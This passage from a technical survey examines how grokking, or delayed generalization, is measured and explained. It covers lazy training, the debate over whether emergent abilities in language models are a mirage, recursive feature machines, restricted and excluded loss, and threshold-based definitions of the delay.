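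The scale α controls how long the network stays lazy. When α is large, small changes in the weights change the output a lot, so the network can fit its training data almost without altering its features. Kumar and colleagues divided the learning rate by α² to keep the initial speed of the output the same for every α. The weights then move by an amount proportional to 1/α. Larger values of α lengthened the delay between the fall in training loss and the fall in test loss, and small values removed it. As α goes to infinity, the network becomes exactly lazy and generalizes poorly however long it trains.

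The number of training examples, P, also has to be in the right range. A lazy network needs on the order of D² examples to learn the quadratic target, while a network that learns features may need only on the order of D. Kumar and colleagues show three cases:

| Training examples | Reliance on linear functions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | rises and stays high | the network fails to generalize |
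| 120 | rises, then falls | the network groks |
| 500 | stays low throughout | the network generalizes without the long delay |

With 50 examples, the trained network did worse on new data than it had with its random starting weights. With 500, chance correlations between linear functions and the targets are much weaker, so the network gains less by fitting them.

This is a good argument for using loss in regression, but most of the insight comes from the three separate terms, which Kumar and colleagues could compute because they knew β and had a formula for the network. In an ordinary network, only the total is available, and in some models the total test loss stays flat while the features improve.

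Kumar and colleagues could lengthen or remove grokking by changing α on handwritten digits and in a one-layer transformer trained on modular addition, as they could on the teacher-student task. The transformer left the lazy regime early and still grokked, so they regard the move from lazy to rich training as sufficient for delayed generalization but not necessary. Prieto and colleagues accept that lazy training explains part of the delay from large initial weights. They add that, with cross-entropy, large weights or logits also make rounding errors more likely, which can keep a network in the lazy regime unless weight decay moves it out.

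### The dispute over sudden abilities in language models

Kumar and colleagues support their choice of loss by citing a dispute about large language models. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. The dispute usually concerns models of different sizes rather than moments in one training run, but it raises the same question about sudden jumps in accuracy.

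Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps come from the choice of metric. Suppose a model has to write a five-digit answer and gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others. Exact-match accuracy, which requires every digit to be right, is p⁵. The expected number of wrong digits is 5(1 − p):

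| Probability that each digit is right | Exact-match accuracy | Expected number of wrong digits |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 2.5 |
| 80% | 33% | 1.0 |
| 95% | 77% | 0.25 |
| 99% | 95% | 0.05 |

From the first row to the second, the number of wrong digits falls by more than half, but the model still gets most answers wrong. If p rises smoothly with model size, accuracy stays near zero for small models and then climbs steeply.

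Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on GPT-3 models doing multiplication and addition. For answers of four or five digits, accuracy jumped with model size. When they scored the same outputs by how many characters would have to change to make them correct, the improvement was smooth. With more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two metrics, exact match and multiple-choice accuracy.

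The parallel with grokking is only partial. In the cases Schaeffer and colleagues describe, the loss improves smoothly and the metric creates the jump. This describes the teacher-student task well, but it doesn't fit the division run of Power and colleagues, where the test loss rises for a long time before it falls. Measuring loss instead of accuracy in that run changes the shape of the curve but doesn't remove the delay.

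Several groups have since found jumps in language models that remain when the metric is changed. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models on the same mixture of text and compared them by their pre-training loss, the average cross-entropy in predicting that text. On MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions, accuracy stayed at about 25%, the level expected from guessing, until the pre-training loss fell to about 2.2. The probability of the right answer also began to rise only at that point.

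A third metric, the Brier score, improved earlier. It adds up the squared errors in the probabilities of all the options, so lower is better. But a model that gives each of the four options a probability of 25%, whatever the question, scores 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75. The models' early improvement only brought their scores down towards 0.75. A continuous score can therefore fall smoothly because a model has stopped making confident guesses, even if it has not begun to learn the answers. The late fall in test loss in Gning and Dohmatob's model, with accuracy at chance, has the same explanation.

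Du and colleagues suggest a link with grokking, although language models usually underfit their training text as a whole. They also point out that loss is a limited yardstick because its value depends on the training text and on how the software divides that text into tokens, the units that the model predicts. A threshold of 2.2 therefore doesn't apply to models trained on other data.

Averages can hide changes too, even when the metric is continuous. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, scored 56 models by the squared gap between 1 and the probability of the right option. Under this score, improvement with scale was smooth on a set of questions in Persian but still sharp on MMLU and arithmetic. When they sorted the questions by difficulty, they found that larger models at first did better on the easy questions and worse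 on the hard ones, and then both trends reversed. These trends roughly canceled out, so the average was flat until the models began to improve on both.

One hard question was about where heat "doesn't flow from". Smaller models gave an average probability of 29% to the option that would be right without the "doesn't", and only 18% to the right one. Test loss in a grokking run is also an average, so it could in principle plateau while the losses on different groups of examples change in opposite directions.

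*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024), a later paper from the group behind the mirage argument, found another limit of continuous metrics. It measured how well scores on individual multiple-choice questions tracked training compute. On one science test, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions when the score was the log-probability of the right answer, but for about 40% when it was that answer's probability relative to the other options. The Brier score did no better, and accuracy did worse.

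This happens because a model's choice also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options, while the log-probability of the right answer does not reflect how the remaining probability is divided among them. The metric that changes most predictably therefore omits information needed to determine whether the model answers correctly.

In 2025 and 2026, few researchers defended either extreme. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, objects that the replotted curves in the mirage paper don't show the jumps "evaporating", although their captions say they do, and that some tasks, including modular arithmetic, still show discontinuities. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) accepts the warning about accuracy but reports abrupt changes in several continuous measures at the same point in training. *From Approximation to Emergence*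 recommends checking whether a jump persists with other metrics, with other ways of prompting the model, and when easy and hard examples are measured separately.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of AI models, concludes that the choice of metric explains some but not all of the reported jumps. Researchers have also seen sharp transitions in continuous metrics, in the losses on single examples and in internal representations during single training runs. The survey recommends continuous metrics for testing whether a jump is robust. It also says that it is still an open question which jumps in behavior reflect a real change in a model's internal mechanisms.

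## Progress that neither loss nor accuracy shows

Test loss can keep changing while accuracy is flat, which is a good reason to plot the loss. But several groups have found steady progress inside a model while both its test loss and its test accuracy were flat.

The clearest example comes from a Recursive Feature Machine, a non-neural method that repeatedly fits its training data exactly and then changes how it compares inputs. Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024) used it to study modular arithmetic in *Emergence in non-neural models*.

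### How a Recursive Feature Machine works

For arithmetic modulo 61, each input x is a list of 122 zeros and ones. The first 61 entries encode the number a and the rest encode b. The target is a list of 61 entries, with a 1 for the right answer and 0s elsewhere.

The method uses a kernel machine, which makes predictions by comparing a new input with every training input:

f(x) = Σ αⱼ k(x, xⱼ)

The kernel k is a formula for how similar two inputs are, and αⱼ holds the weights for training example j, one for each output. One of the two kernels in the paper is

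k(x, x′) = (xᵀMx′)²

where M is a 122 × 122 matrix that determines which features of the inputs count towards their similarity. At the start, M is the identity matrix, so xᵀMx′ is just the number of entries that two pairs have in common.

Each iteration has three steps:

1. Solve a set of linear equations for the weights α that reproduce every training target. This makes the training loss zero without any gradient descent.
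2. At each training input, calculate how much each output would change if each entry of the input changed slightly. If Jⱼ is the matrix of these derivatives for example j, their average gradient outer product is G = (1/n) Σ JⱼJⱼᵀ.
3. Replace M with the matrix square root of G and go back to the first step. This is equivalent to transforming the inputs and applying the original kernel to them.

Suppose there are two inputs and the fitted function is f = 3x₁. Its derivatives with respect to x₁ and x₂ are 3 and 0 everywhere, so G has a 9 in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere. The new M has a 3 in that corner and zeros elsewhere, so the next kernel is (3x₁x₁′)², which ignores x₂ completely. Each round gives more weight to the directions that affected the previous fit.

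The kernel formula also explains why the first fit does badly on new pairs. When M is the identity, the kernel is 4 for identical pairs, 1 for pairs that share one number in the same position, and 0 otherwise. The prediction for a test pair (a, b) is therefore a sum over training pairs in row a plus a sum over training pairs in column b. For addition, as in the modular addition run of Kumar and colleagues, none of those training pairs has the right answer as its target.

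### Eight iterations with a flat test loss

Mallinar and colleagues ran the method for 30 iterations on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division modulo 61. Training loss was zero and training accuracy was 100% at every iteration. For about the first eight iterations, test loss stayed high and nearly constant and test accuracy stayed near zero. Then test loss dropped sharply and test accuracy jumped to 100%. In a similar run modulo 59, test loss began to improve around iteration 10, only a few iterations before accuracy jumped.

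Two measures of the feature matrix M improved gradually from the start. One is based on a pattern in the finished matrix, where the block linking a to b is close to circulant. In a circulant block, each row is the row above moved one place to the right, with the last entry wrapping around to the front, as in the rows (5, 2, 7), (7, 5, 2) and (2, 7, 5). Each entry depends only on the difference between its row and column numbers, modulo the number of rows. Mallinar and colleagues also use "circulant" for the mirror image of this pattern, where each entry depends only on the sum. Addition tables have the same kind of regularity, since a + b doesn't change when a goes up by one and b goes down by one.

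For multiplication and division, the circulant pattern appears only after the rows and columns are reordered. Every non-zero number modulo 61 is a power of 2, and multiplying two powers of 2 adds their exponents. Sorting the numbers by exponent therefore turns multiplication into addition and reveals the pattern.

The circulant deviation measures how much the entries vary along each wrapped diagonal, relative to the overall size of the block, and is zero for an exactly circulant block. It fell almost linearly over the first ten iterations. The other measure, AGOP alignment, is the cosine similarity between the current matrix and the final one, which is 1 if they are identical apart from scale. It also improved steadily while test loss was flat.

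Mallinar and colleagues considered whether the test loss might hide progress because it averages over 61 outputs. Only one output belongs to the right answer, so slow improvement in it could be hard to see. But when they plotted the squared error for the correct output alone, it closely followed the total, with the same flat stretch and sharp fall. Averaging over outputs therefore wasn't hiding progress, though averaging over examples still could have been. Wu and Lo found that averaging over examples can hide opposite trends on easy and hard questions in language models.

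Other experiments indicate that the circulant pattern makes generalization possible. The researchers trained an ordinary kernel machine, which can't learn features, on inputs transformed by random circulant blocks. It generalized better than the Recursive Feature Machine, which has to learn such features. Forcing the blocks to be exactly circulant at each iteration also made the jump happen earlier in a run modulo 97.

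These results are a serious problem for the idea that a continuous loss will show gradual progress where accuracy jumps. At iteration seven, neither loss gives any sign that the model is about to generalize. The features change because the method keeps recalculating which inputs the fitted function is sensitive to, not because of the training loss, which is zero throughout.

The result differs when the horizontal axis is the amount of training data. Mallinar and colleagues trained separate models modulo 97 on different shares of the table and compared them after 30 iterations. Test accuracy rose sharply at a share of about 25%, but test loss improved gradually, so they accept that this jump may be an artifact of the metric. The same method and kind of task can therefore produce one jump in accuracy where test loss improves gradually and another where it doesn't.

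### Neural networks with the same features

Mallinar and colleagues point out that a neural network trained by gradient descent can learn only while its training loss is above zero, so its jump in performance can't be separated from the training loss as it can in their kernel method. Their experiment therefore can't show that the training loss is uninformative in neural networks.

Neural networks show a similar pattern. The researchers trained networks with one hidden layer of 1,024 units on half of each table modulo 61, using squared error and weight decay. Each hidden unit squares its input. These networks also learned circulant features, and for 5 to 10 epochs both feature measures improved while test loss stayed high without improving. The similarity is imperfect because the circulant deviation started to improve late for addition and subtraction, though not for multiplication and division.

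Transforming the inputs with random circulant blocks helped the networks as well. Trained on only 17.5% of the pairs, networks with transformed inputs reached 100% test accuracy within several hundred epochs, while networks with the original inputs hadn't after 3,000.

*Grokking modular arithmetic* (Gromov, 2023) gives a different account of when features form in this type of network. Gromov trained the network with squared error and plain gradient descent, without weight decay. When the network first overfitted, its weights showed no regular waves across the numbers 0 to p − 1. This periodic structure formed only during grokking. Test loss peaked just before the network began to generalize, and around that time training loss began to fall slightly faster.

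The two papers use different training methods and different evidence. Gromov describes whether periodic structure was present, while a similarity score can detect a faint pattern long before it is visible. The choice of measure may therefore affect how early the features seem to improve.

No one could have used circulant deviation or AGOP alignment to predict grokking, because the first requires knowing what the finished features look like and the second requires the finished features themselves. Mallinar and colleagues call such measures "a posteriori". They explain a flat test loss after the run has ended, but they don't replace test loss for monitoring training.

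### Restricted and excluded loss

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, reverse-engineered how a trained network adds, then used that knowledge to analyze its training. Their main network was a one-layer transformer that learned addition modulo 113 from 30% of the input pairs, with cross-entropy loss and weight decay.

They found that the network adds numbers by turning them into angles. For a whole number k, called a frequency, it represents a by the sine and cosine of 2πka/113. Standard trigonometric identities then give the sine and cosine for the sum a + b. For each possible answer c, the network calculates

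cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

This equals 1 when c is the right answer. A full turn of the circle corresponds to 113, so numbers past 112 wrap around.

One frequency isn't enough to pick out the right answer reliably. With k = 14, an answer that is off by 8 still scores 0.998, but with k = 35 it scores −0.990. The network adds up the scores from five frequencies, which Nanda and colleagues call its key frequencies, so only the right answer has a high total.

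To check this explanation, they split the network's logits into waves of different frequencies. Keeping only the waves of the key frequencies reduced the final loss by 70%. In four repeat runs, removing the key frequencies raised the loss to between 6.5 and 11, higher than the 4.73 that would result from giving all 113 answers equal probability.

The two progress measures apply the same operation to earlier versions of the network:

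- Restricted loss is the loss when only the waves used by the general algorithm remain in the logits. It shows how well that algorithm would do alone.
- Excluded loss is the loss on the training data after removing the key frequencies. It shows how well the network fits those data without the general algorithm.

A small example shows why restricted loss can be low when test loss is high. Suppose there are three classes and the first is correct. On a test example, the general algorithm contributes logits of 3, 0 and 0, while what the network memorized about other examples contributes −2, 2 and 0. The total is 1, 2 and 0, so the network chooses the second class and has a loss of 1.41, which is worse than if it gave each class equal probability. Without the memorized part, the network would choose the correct class and have a loss of 0.09.

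Nanda and colleagues divide the main run into three phases:

| Phase | Epochs | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0 to 1,400 | high | high | falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | flat | begins to fall | rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | falls suddenly | keeps falling | levels off |

In the first phase, training loss falls because the network memorizes its examples without using the key frequencies. In the second, training and test loss both stay flat for about 8,000 epochs. But rising excluded loss shows that the network increasingly uses the general algorithm to fit its training data, and falling restricted loss shows that this algorithm is improving. Test loss falls only in the third phase, when weight decay removes what the network memorized.

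The sudden fall in test loss therefore comes after the network has built most of its general solution. Someone using test loss or accuracy to judge when the network learned addition would place it thousands of epochs too late.

But restricted and excluded loss are themselves cross-entropies. Nanda and colleagues also plotted accuracy using only the key frequencies, and it too improved before the network removed its memorized part. In this run, isolating the general algorithm reveals more than switching from accuracy to loss. The ordinary test loss accurately measures how well the whole network predicts new answers, but not how much of a general solution the network contains.

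Excluded loss can also show whether a network is still making progress. When Nanda and colleagues trained a network without weight decay, it memorized its examples but never grokked, and its excluded loss didn't rise. The network trained with weight decay also fitted its training data and did badly on new pairs during the plateau, but its excluded loss rose throughout that period as it built the general algorithm.

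The ordinary loss can hide sudden changes as well as gradual ones. Nanda and colleagues trained another transformer to add five-digit numbers, with new examples at every step. It learned the six digits of the answer at different times, and the loss on each digit fell suddenly. One of these falls couldn't be seen in the average loss because it overlapped with the end of another. Test loss didn't lag behind training loss, since the network almost never saw the same example twice.

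Like the circulant deviation, restricted loss requires knowing the finished solution. The four repeat runs each ended with a different set of three or four key frequencies, so nobody could have chosen the right ones at the start. Nanda and colleagues describe a variant of excluded loss that doesn't require the finished network. It removes each of the 56 possible frequencies in turn and takes the largest loss. Using it still requires knowing that the network will add numbers by turning them into angles.

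The measures also don't predict when the test loss will fall. All five runs finished memorizing by around epoch 1,400, but the later phases happened at different times. Nanda and colleagues say they have no general way to predict when the transition will come. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, grokking is still the controlled setting where researchers have demonstrated progress measures most completely, and they typically derive these measures from the finished mechanism, as in this case.

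### Measuring the representation separately

Chou and colleagues look for measures that don't depend on knowing the algorithm. They split a network into an encoder φ, which is everything up to its last hidden layer, and a readout W, the final linear layer that turns the encoder's output into logits:

f(x) = Wφ(x)

Loss and accuracy depend on the encoder and readout only through this product. If we multiply the encoder's output by any invertible matrix B and replace W with WB⁻¹, the representation changes but every logit stays the same, and so do the loss and accuracy. We therefore can't tell from either metric how much of an improvement is due to the encoder and how much to the readout.

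Three of the measures are especially useful for grokking:

- A linear probe is a new readout that the researchers train on the encoder's output while the encoder stays fixed. If it does much better than the network's own readout, the encoder holds usable information that the network isn't using well.
- The critical dimension is roughly the smallest number of dimensions in which the classes can still be separated by flat boundaries, at least half the time, after a random projection. A lower number means that the classes are easier to tell apart.
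- NTK alignment measures how closely similarities between the encoder's outputs match the labels. Under simplifying assumptions, it determines how fast the loss of a new readout would start to fall.

The critical dimension depends on how many directions separate the classes, as well as on whether a good boundary exists. Suppose two classes are centered at −2 and 2 on one axis, with a standard deviation of 1, and also vary along a second axis that is irrelevant to the label. The best boundary classifies 97.7% of examples correctly, whatever the spread on the second axis. Now project the points onto a line at 45 degrees to both axes. The best accuracy on that line is 97.5% if the standard deviation on the second axis is 0.2, but only 65% if the standard deviation is 5. More directions separate the classes in the first case, so the critical dimension is lower.

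Chou and colleagues tested ordinary networks and transformers on addition modulo 113, composition of permutations of five objects, and sparse parity. In sparse parity, the answer depends on three of 40 inputs, each 1 or −1. They ran each network on each task with three random seeds, but the transformer clearly grokked sparse parity with only one seed.

In every combination, the critical dimension fell gradually, starting before test accuracy began to rise. By the time test accuracy began to rise, about 20–80% of the total fall had happened on training data and about 5–50% on test data. This counts against a strict version of the lazy-to-rich account, in which the features stay fixed until grokking begins. But because the test-data figure was as low as about 5%, in at least one combination nearly all the improvement in how the encoder represents new examples came after test accuracy had started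 to rise.

The researchers also found an imbalance in the readout. Before grokking, NTK alignment was much higher on training data than on test data. The gap peaked around the time training accuracy reached 100% and shrank towards zero as the network generalized. It was much smaller in comparison runs without grokking. Chou and colleagues conclude that the readout adapts to the training examples faster than the encoder develops features that work on new ones.

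They set the start of grokking by test accuracy, not test loss, so these results alone don't show that the encoder improves while test loss is flat. To compare with loss, they correlated the changes in each measure on training data with those on test data over time. The correlation was often negative or close to zero for loss and accuracy, but usually high for the representation measures. They see this as a sign that the representation measures track learning more reliably.

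That conclusion doesn't follow for someone who wants to know how well a network performs on new data. When a run groks in loss, we should expect a low or negative correlation between the changes in training and test loss. The disagreement reflects a real gap in performance, which a measure that moves the same way on both sets would not show. The critical dimension can also change when performance does not, for example when the spread along an irrelevant axis grows and the readout adjusts so that this spread doesn't affect the output.

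### Late generalization on handwritten digits

The same measures cast doubt on a well-known example of grokking outside arithmetic. Liu and colleagues, who also ran the teacher-student experiment, reported delayed generalization on MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits. According to Chou and colleagues, the delay required multiplying the initial weights by more than four and training on only 1,000 of the 60,000 available images.

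Chou and colleagues reproduced the delay by training a network with two hidden layers for 200,000 epochs, using squared error and initial weights six times the usual size. Before test accuracy rose, the linear probe's accuracy fell and the critical dimension increased, so the encoder's representation of the digits was getting worse. The gap between training and test accuracy was also much larger for the network than for the probe, which indicates that the network's own readout had overfitted.

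On MNIST, the late rise in test accuracy thus followed an early decline in the quality of the representation, whereas in the arithmetic tasks the representation had been improving all along. Chou and colleagues call the MNIST example spurious grokking. Both the delay and the early decline disappeared when they used initial weights of the usual size and 10,000 training images.

The researchers changed the weights and the amount of data together, so this comparison shows that the unusual setup was responsible, but not which part of it. They also note that the network ended at about 80% test accuracy, while a support vector machine, a much older type of classifier, can reach almost 98%. They don't say how many training images the support vector machine used, so the network's small training set may explain part of the difference.

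Even if the diagnosis is right, the network did get better at classifying new digits late in training. The dispute is over what caused the improvement, and a test loss curve can't settle it because the loss doesn't separate the encoder's effect from the readout's.

Chou and colleagues found a related problem in double descent runs with some wrong labels. As test accuracy fell, the critical dimension rose, so the representation was getting worse. When test accuracy recovered, NTK alignment became higher for the wrongly labeled training images than for the correctly labeled ones. By this measure, the wrong labels were increasingly driving the readout's updates even as test accuracy improved.

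## How to define and measure grokking

Jeffares and van der Schaar point out that "grokking" has no strict definition and began as an informal description of a model that generalizes long after it overfits. Two researchers can therefore disagree about whether the same run grokked. To measure grokking, some researchers record when accuracy or loss reaches a chosen level, others fit a curve to the accuracy, and Kumar and colleagues go by the shape of the loss curves.

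### When accuracy reaches a set level

A common method is to choose a level a for training accuracy and a level b for test accuracy, and to record the first step at which each is reached:

T_train = min{t : A_train(t) ≥ a}

T_test = min{t : A_test(t) ≥ b}

The delay is T_test − T_train. These first steps are known as hitting times.

*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* measures the delay between reaching 99% training accuracy and reaching 98% test accuracy. The test threshold is lower because some runs stayed above 98% test accuracy for many epochs before matching their training accuracy, and the researchers did not want to count those as grokking. They count a negative delay as zero and take the smallest delay over ten random seeds, so a positive result means that every run generalized late.

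Manir and Rupa (2026), in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, require 99% accuracy on both training and test data and average over seeds. One of their networks, trained on a fifth of the table for addition modulo 97, reached 99% on training data at step 1,000 and on test data at step 33,000. Its test accuracy then leveled off at about 99.35%, so if the requirement had been 99.5%, the same run would not have counted as grokking within its 400,000 steps.

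Four of Manir and Rupa's five runs with this type of network had delays of 20,000, 26,000, 32,000 and 210,000 steps, and the fifth never reached 99%. They report the failed run but leave it out of the average, which is 72,000. The failed run's delay would have been at least 398,000 steps, and including it at that value would raise the average to about 137,000. The median of all five is 32,000, however long the failed run would have taken.

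Hitting times also don't measure how well a network performs during the delay. In Manir and Rupa's experiment, test accuracy on the plateau was about 19.9%. They describe this as near chance, but guessing among 97 answers gives about 1%. The accuracy is probably higher because their network adds its representations of a and b at the start, so it can't distinguish (a, b) from (b, a). About a fifth of the test pairs have their mirror image in the training data, and the network can get those right just by memorizing that data.

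*A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues, 2026) uses an accuracy threshold of 80%. It tests small language models on pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, where guessing gives 50%. Language models train on running text, so these pairs don't come already split into training and test data. To split them, the researchers checked whether the phrase that shows the grammatical contrast in each pair appeared word for word in the training text. Pairs whose phrase appeared there served as training data, and the rest served as test data. The researchers chose 80% because it is well above chance and the models could reach it within the 2,000 steps studied.

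They saved the models every 100 steps, so they could time the delays only to within 100 steps. To check that the delays weren't due to chance, they split the pairs at random 1,000 times, keeping the group sizes the same. For five of the six grammatical patterns, in at least two of three training runs, few random splits gave a delay as long as the real one. The 80% threshold also affected which patterns they studied, because they excluded any that never reached it.

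The required level can decide whether a run groks at all. In the model of Gning and Dohmatob, with one useful feature and many nuisance features, the time needed to reach a test accuracy of p is a fixed unit of time multiplied by

H = (1/(1 − β)) ln[(1 − θ₀ − β)δ / (θ₀(1 − β − δ))]

Here θ₀ is the model's initial reliance on the useful feature, δ is the reliance it needs for an accuracy of p, and β is the relative weight decay. If δ is above 1 − β, the model never reaches p. The table applies the formula to the earlier example with 0.9 nuisance features per training example, where θ₀ is 0.1 and the unit is 1,000 steps:

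| Required test accuracy | Steps without weight decay | Steps with β = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3,100 | 4,300 |
| 90% | 3,500 | 5,500 |
| 95% | 3,800 | 6,800 |
| 99% | 4,100 | never |

The choice of accuracy threshold makes little difference without weight decay. With weight decay, accuracy plateaus at about 97%, so the same run counts as grokking late if the threshold is 95% but as failing to grok if it is 99%.

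For the training data, it may not matter much whether researchers use accuracy or loss. *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* (2026) timed when models fit the training data in modular addition, using either a training accuracy of 99% or a training loss below 0.01. The two times differed by a median of 80 steps, and the choice changed the constants in the paper's formula for the delay by less than 5%.

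### Fitting a curve to accuracy

The S-shaped function that Miller and colleagues fit to both accuracy curves is

A(t) = a erf(s(t − t\*)) + b

Here t\* is the midpoint of the rise and s sets its steepness, while a and b set the range. If accuracy goes from 0% to 100%, a and b are both ½. From the fitted curves, they calculate the relative delay m and two measures of sharpness:

m = t\*_test/t\*_train − 1

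R_rel = s_test/s_train

R_abs = 2a s_test/√π

R_rel compares the steepness of the test and training curves, and R_abs is the test curve's slope at its midpoint. The midpoint is still a chosen level, but it adapts to the curve's range, and fitting the whole rise makes the result less sensitive to noise.

In the linear teacher-student model with λ = 0.9 and a cut-off of 0.001 on the squared error, training accuracy crosses 50% at about step 640 and test accuracy at about step 10,600, so m is about 16. At those points the test curve is about a twelfth as steep as the training curve, so R_rel is about 0.08.

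The test curve is gentler because the slope of accuracy is the product of two slopes:

dA/dt = (dA/dL)(dL/dt)

Accuracy depends on the loss in the same way for training and test data, so dA/dL at 50% accuracy is the same for both. But test accuracy reaches 50% later, when the test loss is falling more slowly. Miller and colleagues use this to explain why, in this model, test accuracy rose more gradually when the delay was longer.

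Their method needs a training curve with a visible S-shape to fit. A network that learns its training data almost at once doesn't produce one, so they used a very strict cut-off of 10⁻¹⁰ in the linear model to delay the rise. They give values of λ from 1.003 to 1.1, but when λ is above 1, the exact test loss never gets as low as the cut-off. Either they used the inverse ratio, or their formulas leave out the part of the test loss that never falls.

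A longer delay doesn't always make the rise gentler. Amir (2026), in *On Grokking and the Dynamics of Generalization*, constructs a model in which it makes the rise sharper. The model learns two training outputs, one at a fast rate κ_f and one at a slow rate κ_s. It classifies a new input z by the sign of

f(z) = z(1 − 2e^(−κ_s t)) + ¼e^(−κ_f t)

The right answer is the sign of z, where |z| is between 1 and 2. At the start every answer is wrong, because the first term equals −z and the second term, ¼, is too small to change the sign of the score. As the slow output improves, all the scores shrink towards zero and change sign at almost the same moment, around t = ln 2/κ_s.

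With κ_f = 1 and κ_s = 0.1, accuracy rises from 0% to 100% within an interval of about 0.16 around t = 6.9. Halving κ_s doubles the delay to 13.9 and shrinks the interval to about 0.01. The test loss (squared error with z as the target) falls by only about 0.1% during that interval. Amir designed the model to prove that this is possible and doesn't suggest that ordinary networks behave this way. But it shows that the delay and the sharpness of the rise have to be measured separately.

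### When the loss reaches a set level

Xu and colleagues define the delay without using accuracy. They choose a level ε for the training loss and a level c for the test loss, with c at least as large as ε. (This ε applies to the average loss, not to the error on one prediction.) They then record two steps:

- t₁ is the last step at which the training loss is at least ε.
- t₂ is the first step at which the test loss is at most c.

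The delay is t₂ − t₁. Using the last step for training means that a brief dip in the training loss doesn't count as a fit.

Their theorem applies to ridge regression, which is linear regression with weight decay. The student's output is w·φ(x), where φ(x) is a fixed list of d features of the input, and the teacher has the same form with weights w\*. There are N training examples, fewer than the number of weights. Each step of gradient descent changes the weights to

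w − (η/N)ΦᵀΦ(w − w\*) − ηγw

where η is the learning rate, γ is the weight decay, and Φ is a table with the features of one training example in each row.

The training data constrain at most N directions, so only weight decay acts on the other d − N or more. Let u be the part of w in those other directions. After t steps,

u_t = (1 − ηγ)^t u₀

If the initial weights are random with variance ν², the squared length of u₀ is very likely to be at least (d − N)ν²/2. This random part adds errors on new inputs, and the test loss can't fall to c until u has shrunk to a length of √(c/σ) + ‖w\*‖, where σ is the smallest mean square of the features along any direction. Solving for t gives a lower bound on t₂:

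t₂ ≥ ln[(d − N)ν² / (2(√(c/σ) + ‖w\*‖)²)] / (4ηγ)

The training loss falls at a speed that depends on the data:

t₁ ≤ N ln(6b²‖w₀‖²/ε) / (2ηκ)

Here b is the greatest length of any feature list, w₀ denotes the initial weights, and κ is the smallest non-zero eigenvalue of ΦᵀΦ. This bound doesn't contain γ, while the bound on t₂ is proportional to 1/γ. Reducing the weight decay can therefore make the delay arbitrarily long. With no weight decay, u never shrinks, so the student may never generalize.

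The theorem also guarantees that the test loss eventually falls to ε or below if there are enough training examples, the number of weights sufficiently exceeds the number of examples, and γ and η are small enough. The bounds then hold with high probability.

For their experiments, Xu and colleagues derive simpler bounds for normally distributed features. With 100 examples, 1,000 weights, η = 1, γ = 0.0001 and both cut-offs at 0.01, t₁ is at most about 1,500 steps and t₂ is at least about 12,000. Dividing γ by 100 raises the bound on t₂ to about 1.2 million and leaves the bound on t₁ unchanged.

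### What a cut-off on the loss repairs

A hitting time in loss needs a cut-off, just as threshold accuracy does. The two are equivalent in the linear teacher-student model of Levi and colleagues, where 95% accuracy corresponds to a loss of a quarter of the accuracy cut-off. Measuring the delay in loss therefore gives the same results as the earlier sweep over accuracy cut-offs, about 75 steps at a loss of 0.25 and 20,500 steps at a loss of 0.00025.

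*A Bayesian Perspective on the Role of Epistemic Uncertainty for Delayed Generalization* (2026) notes the same equivalence. It also measures the delay using the time when the model's uncertainty about whether a prediction will fall within the cut-off is highest. In the linear model, this happens at 50% accuracy. The same slowly learned directions determine the delay whichever method is used.

Requiring c to be at least ε prevents one kind of false delay. Suppose a network's training and test losses are equal at every step. If c were smaller than ε, the test loss would reach c after the training loss reached ε, so there would seem to be a delay even though the network does equally well on both sets.

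The two losses must also use the same formula. Xu and colleagues halve the squared error in the training loss but not in the test loss. With c = ε, a student with a mean squared error of 1.5ε on both sets would count as having fitted its training data but not as having generalized. Setting c to at least 2ε would fix this.

Choosing c much larger than ε also makes the definition require a large gap. In the linear model with λ = 0.9, the training loss reaches ε = 0.00025 at about step 2,400. The test loss reaches 0.0025 at about step 10,000, so there is a delay even if c is ten times ε. But the test loss reaches 0.025 at about step 2,100, so there is no delay if c is 100 times ε.

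Comparing loss on one set with accuracy on the other loses these protections. Amir starts the clock when the training loss falls to ε and stops it when test accuracy reaches a set level. In the model with a fast and a slow training output, the loss is

L_train = ½(a²e^(−2κ_f t) + b²e^(−2κ_s t))

where a and b are now the two training targets. The theorem requires ε to be greater than b²/2, so the model can count as having fitted its training data before it has learned anything about the slow output. For example, if a = 1 and b = 0.1, the loss starts at 0.505. With ε = 0.006, the delay grows without limit as κ_s shrinks. With ε = 0.001, the training loss reaches its cut-off only after test accuracy has jumped, and the delay disappears.

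For cross-entropy, the earlier bound on the error rate suggests a safer cut-off of 0.0139, because a training loss at or below that value guarantees a training accuracy of at least 98%. If the test level is also 98%, a network that does equally well on both sets can't show a delay.

A fixed c still doesn't show whether the network has learned the task. In the ridge regression experiments with 1,000 weights, the targets are so small that a student that always outputs zero has a test loss of 0.001, a tenth of the 0.01 cut-off. A student can therefore pass just by losing its large random weights. With only 100 examples, it could learn about a tenth of the teacher's squared weight and end with a test loss of about 0.0009, barely better than always outputting zero. The theorem also covers stricter cut-offs, but the number of examples it requires grows as 1/ε².

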